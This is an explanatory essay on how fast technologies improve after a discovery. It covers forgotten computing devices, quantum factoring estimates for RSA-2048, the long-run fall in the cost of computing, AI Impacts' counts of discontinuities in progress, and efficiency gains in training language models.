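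Faster hardware cut the training time from three days on a Sun workstation to 90 seconds on a laptop, a factor of nearly 3,000. The speedup did not reduce the errors by itself, but it let Karpathy run the series of trials he needed to find his improvements. The improved version needs almost four times as much training, so a single trial would have taken close to twelve days in 1989.

The rerun also understates how much hardware and data mattered, because even a tiny network can read digits. By Karpathy's estimates, a modern network for photographs does about ten million times as much arithmetic per image as the digit network, and the largest training sets contain a billion images or more. At the Sun workstation's speed, one pass through a billion images would take several hundred million years, and better methods could not have made up for that.

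Some of the delay came from most researchers' mistaken belief that networks with many layers were too hard to train. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues revived interest in these networks by training one layer at a time, but this method became much less important once researchers adopted simpler units, which would have run well on the computers of 1990. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, writes that available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced progress in the field. Slow computers probably also helped keep the mistaken belief alive, since testing it took so much computing time.

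### Devices that silicon overtook

A Josephson junction is a switch made of two superconductors separated by a very thin insulator. Superconductors carry current without resistance when they are cold enough. The junction carries a small current at zero voltage, but above a certain current it switches, within trillionths of a second, to a state with a voltage across it. The two states can represent 0 and 1. Josephson junctions were faster than the transistors of the 1970s and used far less power, but they had to be kept in liquid helium at about −269 °C.

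IBM had already tried an older superconducting switch, the cryotron. Physics Today's *Between research and development* says that IBM once had 100 people working on it, with funding from the US National Security Agency, and had given it up by 1965. IBM then spent nearly twenty years on Josephson computing. According to the encyclopedia article *Superconducting computing*, one justification for the cost was that people expected Moore's law to level off soon. Moore's law continued, and IBM was funding improvements to Josephson junctions almost alone while a whole industry funded improvements to silicon. IBM closed the programme in 1983.

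The technology itself worked. Tech Monitor reports that Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory went on to build a complete Josephson computer on four chips. The laboratory claimed a billion instructions per second for a fraction of the power of a comparable machine. But a new device has to beat the version of the old one that is on sale when the new one is ready. If the new device starts out *A* times better than a rival whose performance doubles every *d* years, and the new device does not improve, its lead lasts *d* × log₂ *A* years. At a doubling time of two years, a tenfold lead lasts about six and a half years and a hundredfold lead about thirteen, both shorter than IBM's programme.

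Magnetic bubble memory stored each bit as a small magnetized region, or bubble, in a film on a slice of garnet, and magnetic fields moved the bubbles past a detector. Like a disk, it kept its data without power, but it had no moving parts. Nearly every major electronics firm was interested by the mid-1970s, and research cost an estimated $1 billion, according to the Computer History Museum's *Innovative Ideas & Stepping Stones Part I*. Hard disks and memory chips then overtook it.

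Lo-tech's *Shugart and the Bubble* compares an Intel bubble memory board, which drew 32 watts and held half a megabyte, with the ST-506 hard disk of 1980. The disk held ten times as much in about three times the volume, delivered data ten times as fast and needed less than a tenth of the power per kilobyte. Its maker doubled the capacity the following year. According to ChipsEtc's *Texas Instruments bubble memory module (1977)*, three large firms left the business in 1981, and Intel, one of the last to remain, sold its bubble division in 1986.

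Gallium arsenide failed even though it kept its main advantage, which is that electrons move through it several times faster than through silicon. In the 1980s many engineers thought that fast computers would switch to it. But it has no equivalent of the oxide that grows on silicon, so nobody could make good MOSFETs from it in the ordinary way. Its p-type form also conducts poorly, which makes it a bad fit for CMOS, the low-power design that pairs n-type and p-type transistors. Its crystals are also brittle and expensive. Seymour Cray built his Cray-3 supercomputer from gallium arsenide, but his company delivered only one machine before going bankrupt in 1995.

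Yet gallium arsenide is a commercial success in lasers and in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones. Charge-coupled devices have a similar history. Bell Labs developed them to store data, and disks quickly surpassed them, but the devices became the image sensors in telescopes and digital cameras. Whether such a technology counts as having become useful depends on the use the forecaster had in mind.

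### Survivorship bias

Averaging the waiting times of famous technologies leaves out most of these cases. The Computer History Museum's *1977* lists eleven forgotten kinds of memory from an exhibition, including plated wire, thin film and core rope, with artifacts dating from 1962 to 1979. Some were useful in their day (core rope memory held the programs that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon), but they rarely appear on charts of progress in computing. Even this list includes only technologies that people built and kept, so it omits ideas that failed before there was anything to exhibit.

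Leaving out the failures makes success look more likely than it was. It also makes improvement look faster, since the surviving technologies won partly because they improved faster than their rivals. Average waiting times tend to look too short, because a technology that is still waiting has no end date and is left out of the average, although it is probably one of the slow ones. In 2010, extreme-ultraviolet lithography was 24 years old and no factory was using it for mass production, so a list of successes compiled that year would have omitted it. Statisticians can account for such a case by recording the wait as "at least 24 years", but only if they have a list of discoveries made before anyone knew how each one would turn out.

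The three devices that failed all worked, but each was meant to replace silicon chips or hard disks in a job they already did and were getting better at every year. Giant magnetoresistance, by contrast, improved the hard disk itself, and neural networks run on ordinary chips, so they benefited from the same progress that the Josephson computer could not match. A useful question about a new device is therefore whether it competes with an improving technology or builds on it. However, this pattern comes from five well-known cases, and survivorship bias is strongest in well-known cases.

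### Quantum computing, still waiting

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could efficiently factor large numbers. The RSA encryption system relies on ordinary computers being unable to do this. A common form, RSA-2048, uses numbers of 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, while the factoring record for ordinary computers is 829 bits, according to Bagourd, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms*. A quantum computer that factors such keys would therefore not face the kind of competition from ordinary computers that the Josephson computer lost.

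Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the search for a period. To factor *N*, it picks a number *a* and finds the period *r* with which the remainders repeat when *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on are divided by *N*. If *r* is even, *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1 usually each share a factor with *N*. With *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so *r* is 4 and *a*^(*r*/2) is 49. The two numbers are then 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

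For a 617-digit number, the period *r* is far too large to find by listing remainders. Finding *r* is the only step that needs a quantum computer. Its qubits can hold combinations of 0 and 1, which lets it process a vast number of exponents together and make wrong values of *r* cancel out.

Qubits make errors so often that a long calculation would fail without error correction. In 1995 and 1996 physicists worked out how a group of physical qubits could protect one "logical" qubit. The logical qubit's error rate is proportional to (*p*/*p*_th)^((*d*+1)/2), where *p* is the error rate of the physical components, *p*_th is a threshold, and *d*, the "distance", measures the size of the code. Increasing *d* by two makes logical errors ten times rarer if *p* is a tenth of the threshold, but a bigger code makes them more common if *p* is above the threshold.

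This protection accounts for most of the qubits in any design for breaking RSA. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring an RSA-2048 number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) reduced the estimate to less than a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week, under the same hardware assumptions. An approximate form of arithmetic reduced the number of logical qubits from more than 6,000 to about 1,400. Most of those are idle at any moment, so Gidney stored the idle ones in a denser code that uses 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352. He also used a more efficient way to prepare the special quantum states that the hardest operations consume.

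The requirement fell about twentyfold in six years, halving every 1.4 years, without anyone building a better qubit. Engineering after a discovery usually improves an existing device, but much of the work here has gone into designing a machine that nobody has built.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware. The much lower estimates published in 2026 all change those assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) connects each qubit to more distant ones, which permits denser error-correcting codes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms that lasers can move. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) comes mostly from the French company Alice & Bob and assumes its superconducting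 "cat" qubits, which very rarely suffer bit-flips, one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting, linked to nearest neighbours | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | The same | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | Superconducting, with longer links | Under 100,000 | 1 month |
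| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Movable atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

Joining these rows into one trend line would be a mistake, because they assume different hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Google, plots only estimates with comparable hardware. It points out that the Pinnacle design needs every qubit to connect to ten others, and that half a million simpler qubits may be easier to build than 100,000 of these. Estimates vary widely even for one type of qubit. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) describes a design that needs about five times as many atoms as Cain and colleagues' 97-day design. Cain and colleagues also describe machines with only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but those would take years to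 factor one key.

The lowest number in the table also depends on the boldest assumption, that a cat qubit goes about 100 years between bit-flips. Alice & Bob have measured 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that an hour would be enough with an extra layer of protection, which would require about 45,000 qubits. Their main design contains 1,433 logical qubits, so even flawless physical qubits could reduce its total qubit count only about sixteenfold. Reducing it further would require finding an algorithm that needs fewer logical qubits.

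### The machines of late 2026

The best evidence that quantum error correction works as the theory predicts comes from Helios, a Quantinuum processor that uses 98 charged atoms as qubits. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) protected one logical qubit with 13, 37 and then 73 physical qubits, for code distances of 3, 5 and 7. The logical error rate per round of correction fell from about 550 in a million to about 38 and then about 5. Hughes (2026) reports in *A new record in quantum error correction* that the last figure is a record. However, it comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs and could easily be off by nearly a factor of two.

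Each increase in distance cut the error rate by a factor of about twelve. Gidney's design needs a logical error rate of about one in 10¹⁵. If the twelvefold gains continued, Helios's method would reach that rate after nine more increases, at distance 25, with about 940 physical qubits per logical qubit. Trapped atoms are also slow. *The Pinnacle Architecture* estimates that a million of them, with a low error rate, would need almost three months to factor one key.

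Other machines are ahead on other measures. Cain and colleagues report error-corrected processing on up to 500 movable atoms, and an array that holds 6,100 atoms but does not yet compute with them. IBM has run experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard" operations, according to OKDiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. The US Department of Energy is offering up to $215 million in a competition to reach 100 logical qubits and 100,000 such operations by the end of 2028. To get there from IBM's 438, the number of hard operations would have to double about every three months. Each run of Gidney's algorithm takes around 700 million, which is another 13 doublings. The comparison is rough because IBM has not defined a hard operation precisely. NEC, which made the first superconducting qubit in 1999, recently abandoned its machine, which had only eight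 qubits.

Quantum computers have barely begun to factor numbers. Bagourd and colleagues report that experimenters used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, and that a 2019 attempt to factor 35 succeeded 14 percent of the time. They warn that many claims about larger numbers rely on circuits that the experimenters simplified using factors they already knew.

*Factoring six-digit integers with superconducting quantum circuits* (2026) reports factoring numbers up to 113,569, but with a different method, which encodes possible factors in finely spaced settings of a microwave signal. The spacing is inversely proportional to the square root of the number, and at six digits it was already narrower than the blur in the signal. For an RSA-2048 key, it would have to be about 10³⁰⁵ times finer. The number 113,569 is also 337 squared, so a pocket calculator can factor it by taking its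 square root.

Quantum factoring is not yet useful 32 years after Shor's paper, but extreme-ultraviolet lithography took about as long to become useful, so age alone is weak evidence that quantum factoring will fail. Gidney does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he agrees with a draft US plan to phase out vulnerable encryption after that year, because he does not want security to depend on progress being slow.

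### The wait before the discovery

There is also a wait before a discovery, between when an invention first becomes possible and when someone makes it. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, studied whether a wide range of inventions could have been made sooner, with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published his prompt and the full output for every case.

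Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most of the inventions it covers could not have come much earlier than they did. The aeroplane needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so powered flight was feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have, and the Jacquard loom and canning were also quite late.

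These dates are a language model's judgements made with hindsight. Anyone who knows how the Wrights succeeded will name the light engine as the missing part, and nobody can rerun history without it to test that. Publishing the output lets historians check the reasoning case by case, but it cannot remove the hindsight. The sample also has a survivorship bias, because it contains only inventions that someone eventually made. An invention that has been possible for two centuries but that nobody has thought of yet would have one of the longest waits, and Potter could not have included it.

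If the result is right, someone forecasting when a technology will arrive should instead forecast when its last missing prerequisite will, since inventors usually follow fairly soon. This helps most when the prerequisite is already improving along a measurable trend, as engines were in the 1880s. It helps less with quantum factoring, where physicists have known since 1996 that they need many qubits working together below the error threshold but still cannot say when they will have enough.

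## Do breakthroughs speed progress up, or does the trend run straight through them?

A discovery that becomes useful can appear on a chart of progress as a jump, where many years' worth of improvement arrives at once, or as a steeper slope from then on. It can also leave the trend unchanged, if the new device starts out level with the old one and improves at the same rate. Computing is a good place to look for these effects because records of its cost span several complete changes of technology.

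### The cost of computing since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, from early calculators to the computers of 2006, with a person calculating by hand. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

Machines of different eras do different work, so Nordhaus linked several measures. For mechanical calculators he used the time needed to add, and if a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator would add repeatedly. For computers built from about the Second World War to 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also accounts for memory and the speed of input and output. For later machines he used benchmarks, standard sets of programs for comparing computers.

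Errors could accumulate across so many links in the index, so Nordhaus checked it by having a Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. On this arithmetic alone, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times in the index. The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of his 32 devices from before 1940, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. The operator's skill also mattered. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

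Nordhaus estimates that computing has improved on manual calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure. His detailed results give slightly different figures of about 2 trillion for speed, 7 trillion for price after inflation, and 73 trillion for price relative to wages.

Nearly all of this came after the Second World War. A statistical test dates the break in the trend to 1944, though it cannot rule out neighbouring years. The table shows Nordhaus's estimates of how fast the price of computing fell in each period. His rates are logarithmic, so the time the price takes to halve is ln 2 (0.693) divided by the rate.

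| Period | Fall in price per year | Halving time | Main technology in new machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years | Mechanical parts |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | Transistors |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | Integrated circuits |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | Integrated circuits, including microprocessors |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | Microprocessors |
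| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | Microprocessors |

The move from mechanical parts to electronics changed the pace of progress enormously. The estimates show no speed-up after the moves to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and if anything prices fell a little more slowly after each. But the estimates are too rough to rule out a moderate effect. For the change of pace in 1955, the 95 percent range runs from a speed-up of 19 percentage points a year to a slowdown of 24.

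The other clear speed-up, in 1985, came without a new kind of device. Nordhaus points out that the gains in the last three decades of his data came from improving one underlying technology, the stored-program computer with a microprocessor descended from Intel's 4004 of 1971. Part of the explanation may be that chip makers were moving to CMOS in the 1980s and that smaller transistors were also faster under Dennard scaling. Between 1982 and 2001, computing power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law alone would imply.

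Nordhaus could not explain the slow decade before that. It begins around the time his index switches from Knight's formula to modern benchmarks, so it could be an artefact of the measurement. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by an acceleration. But their data came from John McCallum's collection of computer prices and performance, which Nordhaus also used, so their result is only weak evidence that the slowdown was real.

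### A break or a gradual acceleration?

This history can also be described as a gradual acceleration rather than a sudden break. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied the cost and record performance of storage, communication and calculation. Five of their six series go back to the nineteenth century, and they rejected a constant doubling time in all six.

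They fitted a smoothly accelerating curve, *y*(*t*) = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*), where *α* and *β* set the level and the pace. As *λ* approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. When *λ* is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. They also fitted two exponentials joined at a break, but could not tell from the data which shape was right. They therefore do not interpret the best-fitting break as a technological revolution, and explicitly differ from Nordhaus on this.

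The two shapes lead to very different forecasts. After a break, the new pace continues until something else changes it. On the smooth curve, the pace keeps quickening until the doubling time reaches zero and performance becomes infinite, so the curve must fail before then. The curve has fit poorly since 2011. AI Impacts found that from about 2011 to 2017, the arithmetic speed a dollar could buy grew tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, which is a doubling time of three to five years, much longer than in the 1990s.

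### Poor first versions, then faster progress

Outside computing, breakthroughs seem to change the pace of progress more often. Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, claims that first versions are poor and that progress then speeds up, and he gives examples from several fields. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.

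His explanation is that the easiest way to reach a milestone is to ignore everything else a useful product needs. Theodore Maiman, for example, built the first laser while his competitors worked on designs that were more practical but harder to get right.

Korzekwa's clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon, which was usable at once. He thinks secrecy, urgency and extremely scarce materials forced its designers to solve the practical problems before they had tested the basic principle. One reader objected that the real reason was physics, since a bomb needs a critical mass and a small first version was therefore impossible. Korzekwa replied that an easier first device would have been larger and heavier, but not necessarily weaker. For example, a gun-type plutonium bomb would have been too long to fit on an aircraft.

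He cites optical fibre and the laser as examples of faster progress. Telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth times distance, doubled every six years before fibre and every two years after it. The highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and every six months for more than 15 years after the laser arrived in 1960.

In the laser example, these averages hide the fact that the pace picked up before the laser existed. Doubling every ten years from 1800 to 1945 would be about 23,000-fold growth. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts growth before the 1940s at about half a percent a year, which would give only one doubling in 140 years. Most of the gain before 1945 must therefore have come from the explosively driven flashes of argon gas that the Manhattan Project developed in the early 1940s. Lasers then kept up the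 faster pace for decades.

Korzekwa calls the claim about faster progress less robust than the one about poor first versions. He names Moore's law and similar hardware trends as an obvious counterexample, since they stayed remarkably smooth through major changes of technology. He gives a 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. If all four were equally doubtful and independent, each would still have an 84% chance of being mostly right (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5).

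A bigger problem is that Korzekwa took most of his cases from those AI Impacts had first noticed as possible sudden jumps. A reader pointed out that computers, guns and mobile phones developed without such jumps, and that AI might too. Korzekwa agreed that the objection was basically right.

### Counting the jumps

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in progress as evidence on whether AI will leap suddenly to superhuman ability. It calls these jumps discontinuities and measures them by how many years early a level of performance arrives. In its example, a measure has been growing by two units a year. The last data point, five years ago, was 600, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

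In an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings. By Grace's account, the power of explosives relative to TNT went from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings. An early nuclear weapon reached about 4,500, another 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,500 years at that pace. (AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000.)

Measuring jumps in years of prior progress makes them look small in fast-moving fields. If explosives had already been doubling in power every two years, the same leap would have put nuclear weapons only about 22 years ahead of the trend. At that pace, a jump worth a century would require an improvement of about a million billion times (2⁵⁰), which almost no breakthrough in modern computer hardware could achieve.

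AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
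| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

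Large, clear jumps of this kind accounted for an average of 14 percent of the progress in a trend, and 38 percent among trends that had at least one.

Several of the ten events were not breakthroughs in the sense of introducing a new principle. The Paris Gun was simply a very large gun, and the *Great Eastern* was a very large ship that never filled its holds. The size of a jump can also depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and measured against a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

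Some jumps came from gradual progress that had to cross a threshold before it counted. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly nearly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, so by the time one had the range, in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks the jump from missiles could have been forecast. An unpowered missile must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone watching rockets improve could have worked out that the record for crossing speed would jump when their range became intercontinental.

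The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge advance, but it worked poorly. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

AI Impacts found no jump of ten or more years ahead of the trend in chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018. Even a 2008 result only four years ahead stood out. AI Impacts also found no such jump in telecommunications, even though fibre had cut the doubling time to a third of what it had been. AlexNet's winning error rate in 2012 was only a few years ahead of the trend, but this is weak evidence because the contest had only two earlier years of data. The error rate also doesn't measure AlexNet's wider effect on the field.

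None of the 21 areas is computing hardware, but Nordhaus's figures allow a similar test. The typical machine of 1900–39 had 17.8 times the computing power of a person, and the typical machine of the 1940s had 1,670 times. At the earlier growth rate of 2.4 percent a year, that increase would have taken about 190 years, but it took about 24. Electronic computing would therefore count as a jump of around 165 years in power, and a similar calculation gives about 90 years in cost. These estimates are only a rough guide because they compare median machines from a period with very poor data.

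### How often should a forecaster expect a jump?

Twelve of AI Impacts' 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large and clear jump. This share is too high for technology in general because the group looked for cases likely to contain jumps. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, offered a bounty for more, and searched for images of graphs with abrupt changes. It then favoured the most promising cases with usable data. AI Impacts therefore calls the frequency an upper bound. It describes the bound as loose, partly because it followed some trends only briefly and could have missed jumps outside that period.

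Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He judged that 12 of the 50, or 24 percent, had a big one. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave him 4 out of 50, and he rounded that to about 10 percent. Among technologies that do have a big jump, the average wait was 88 years from the technology's start or from 1750, whichever was later, so he estimated the chance of the jump at about 1 percent a year.

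An AI Impacts researcher replied that a third might be too low. The group had studied seven of the technologies Sempere thought likely to have had big jumps, and three had passed its test. But some of his categories, such as robotics, cover many technologies, so they would probably include a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere answered that the sample was too small to show his guess was wrong.

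Another critic thought the exercise nearly useless because, with enough hindsight and enough variables, almost anything can be made to look continuous. This critic would ask instead whether a change came too fast for the people who had to respond to it. Sempere replied that he was not looking for continuity, and gave radar as an example. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a jump because it improved so quickly and made German submarines much less effective.

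His estimate avoids AI Impacts' selection bias but relies on quick personal judgements, often without a fixed measure. For example, he counts the transistor as a discontinuity because of how well it could be miniaturized, although it caused no visible jump in Nordhaus's prices. For AI, he raised his probability of a large, clear jump from 10 to 30 percent, and says he had no principled method for this.

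### Overlapping S-curves

One explanation for smooth long-run trends is that they consist of many short S-curves, like the waves in chip density. If so, the long-run doubling time depends only on the size and spacing of the waves, not on how steeply each one climbs. Each breakthrough keeps the trend going, and the trend bends only when a breakthrough is late or unusually large.

Ge and colleagues proved a similar result for S-curves that are multiplied together and evenly spaced. Growth stays roughly exponential until the last inflection point, gradually slowing as the older curves flatten, and then it stops. This kind of smooth trend depends on breakthroughs even though none is visible in it.

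*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* tests the idea on the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. It scores three descriptions of the data on closeness of fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. An exponential with one change of pace scores −26, two S-curves score −40, and six S-curves score −46. By the usual interpretation of such scores, the data support six curves about 20 times as strongly as two.

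This is evidence for waves, but fitting six S-curves takes 18 parameters, and there are at most 55 yearly data points. The study also matched the waves to inventions only after it had identified the waves, and the match is loose. For example, it links one wave to Intel's 80486 processor, which resulted from denser transistors and so hardly explains them.

The study projected that transistor density would level off after one or two more waves. Its sixth wave ends at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. NVIDIA's Rubin has about 210 million, so the industry has had roughly one more tenfold wave and may have begun another, which is too few to properly test the projected ceiling.

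The explanation also requires new methods to arrive at fairly regular intervals. The FinFET, which went unused until the industry needed it, suggests how this can happen even when discoveries are irregular. An industry with a stock of demonstrated but unused ideas can make fairly regular improvements, at least until the stock runs out.

### Measures that average over parts

A second explanation is that a broad measure dilutes a breakthrough in any one part. Knight's formula, which Nordhaus used for the years when transistors replaced tubes, multiplies a computer's memory by its word length (minus a constant) and divides by the total time for calculation and for input and output. If a machine spends half its time on calculation and half on input and output, a processor ten times as fast cuts the total time by 45%, and the index rises only 1.8-fold. Early transistors also cost about ten times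 as much as tubes, so there was little reason to expect the price of computing to change suddenly when they arrived.

If averaging across parts fully explained smooth progress, measures that depend on fewer parts should have more sudden jumps. Grace expected this, but AI Impacts' cases do not clearly support it. The eight basic technical measures, such as the energy of particle accelerators, averaged one discontinuity each. Single features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6, even though a ship has many parts.

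The pattern is clearer when features are compared with overall performance. Six measures that came closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged only 0.3 discontinuities. A builder can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others, as the designer of the *Great Eastern* did with size, but improving everything at once is much harder. The cost of computing is closer to a measure of overall performance, which may partly explain why its trend is so smooth. Each group has few cases, though, and AI Impacts did not choose them at random.

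The choice of measure can create a trend. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) examines bows, muskets and rifles. Their projectiles' energy follows no simple trend, but the value of a formula combining several weapon attributes rises smoothly and faster than exponentially for about 800 years. The study derived both the formula and the shape of the growth from the historical data, so some of the smoothness comes from the method.

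Taking the best performance of any technology, as Nagy and colleagues did, has a different effect from averaging. A new technology that starts below the record can improve for years without affecting it. When it overtakes the old one, the record line bends upwards without jumping. Poor first versions followed by faster progress would produce this pattern. Bends are common in AI Impacts' data, where 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace. In 14 of those, at least one such change came with a discontinuity, which suggests that a jump often starts a faster period. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

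### The change of pace in AI

AI progress also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. The best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October, enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September. Since then the best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI.

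This change is visible even in an average over many tests, presumably because the new training improved results on many of them at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three of four measures. The exception is based on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not concentrated on training models for such conditions, but a speed-up would also be hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data.

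The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole acceleration to reasoning models. The index sped up five months before o1-preview came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster trend to February or March 2024 and notes that several models on that trend lack built-in step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models may have joined an acceleration that had already begun, much as the laser did.

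## How much better have the methods for training language models become since the transformer?

Language models improve partly because developers use more computing power to train them, so a better model does not necessarily mean better methods. To isolate the effect of methods, researchers estimate the compute efficiency gain, the factor by which a newer method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Most of the estimates below are between 1.5× and 3× a year. Much of that gain may come from one discovery, the transformer, whose advantage grows as developers train larger models.

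The transformer is a design for neural networks that Google researchers published in 2017. It replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one piece at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory of what it has read. A transformer keeps the earlier pieces available and calculates which of them matter for each new one.

### Measuring a better method

The most direct approach is to pick a level of performance and measure how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this, and also holds training compute fixed to track how capability rises. Both methods require knowing each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret. Tests also become too easy within a few years, so a trend line may be based on only a few models. Ho (2026), in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a newsletter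 article for Epoch AI, notes that such lines have occasionally implied gains of 30,000× a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used a formula and a much larger collection of models. They gathered results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and had enough information to use around 231, dating from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by the loss on standard collections of text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next. A loss of 5.3 means the model is about as uncertain as if 200 pieces were equally likely to come next (e^5.3 ≈ 200).

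Their formula builds on an earlier finding that loss falls smoothly as models and their training data grow:

*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the model, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in the training data. The constants *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* come from fitting the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like a larger model and more data, multiplying *N* by e^(*g*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D* by e^(*h*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) in year *Y*, where *Y*₀ is a reference year. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the two growth rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(*g* + *h*) years.

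The estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7× a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. Even at that pace, better methods reduced loss less than the growth in compute did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of roughly 2–6× a year, from a 2024 study.

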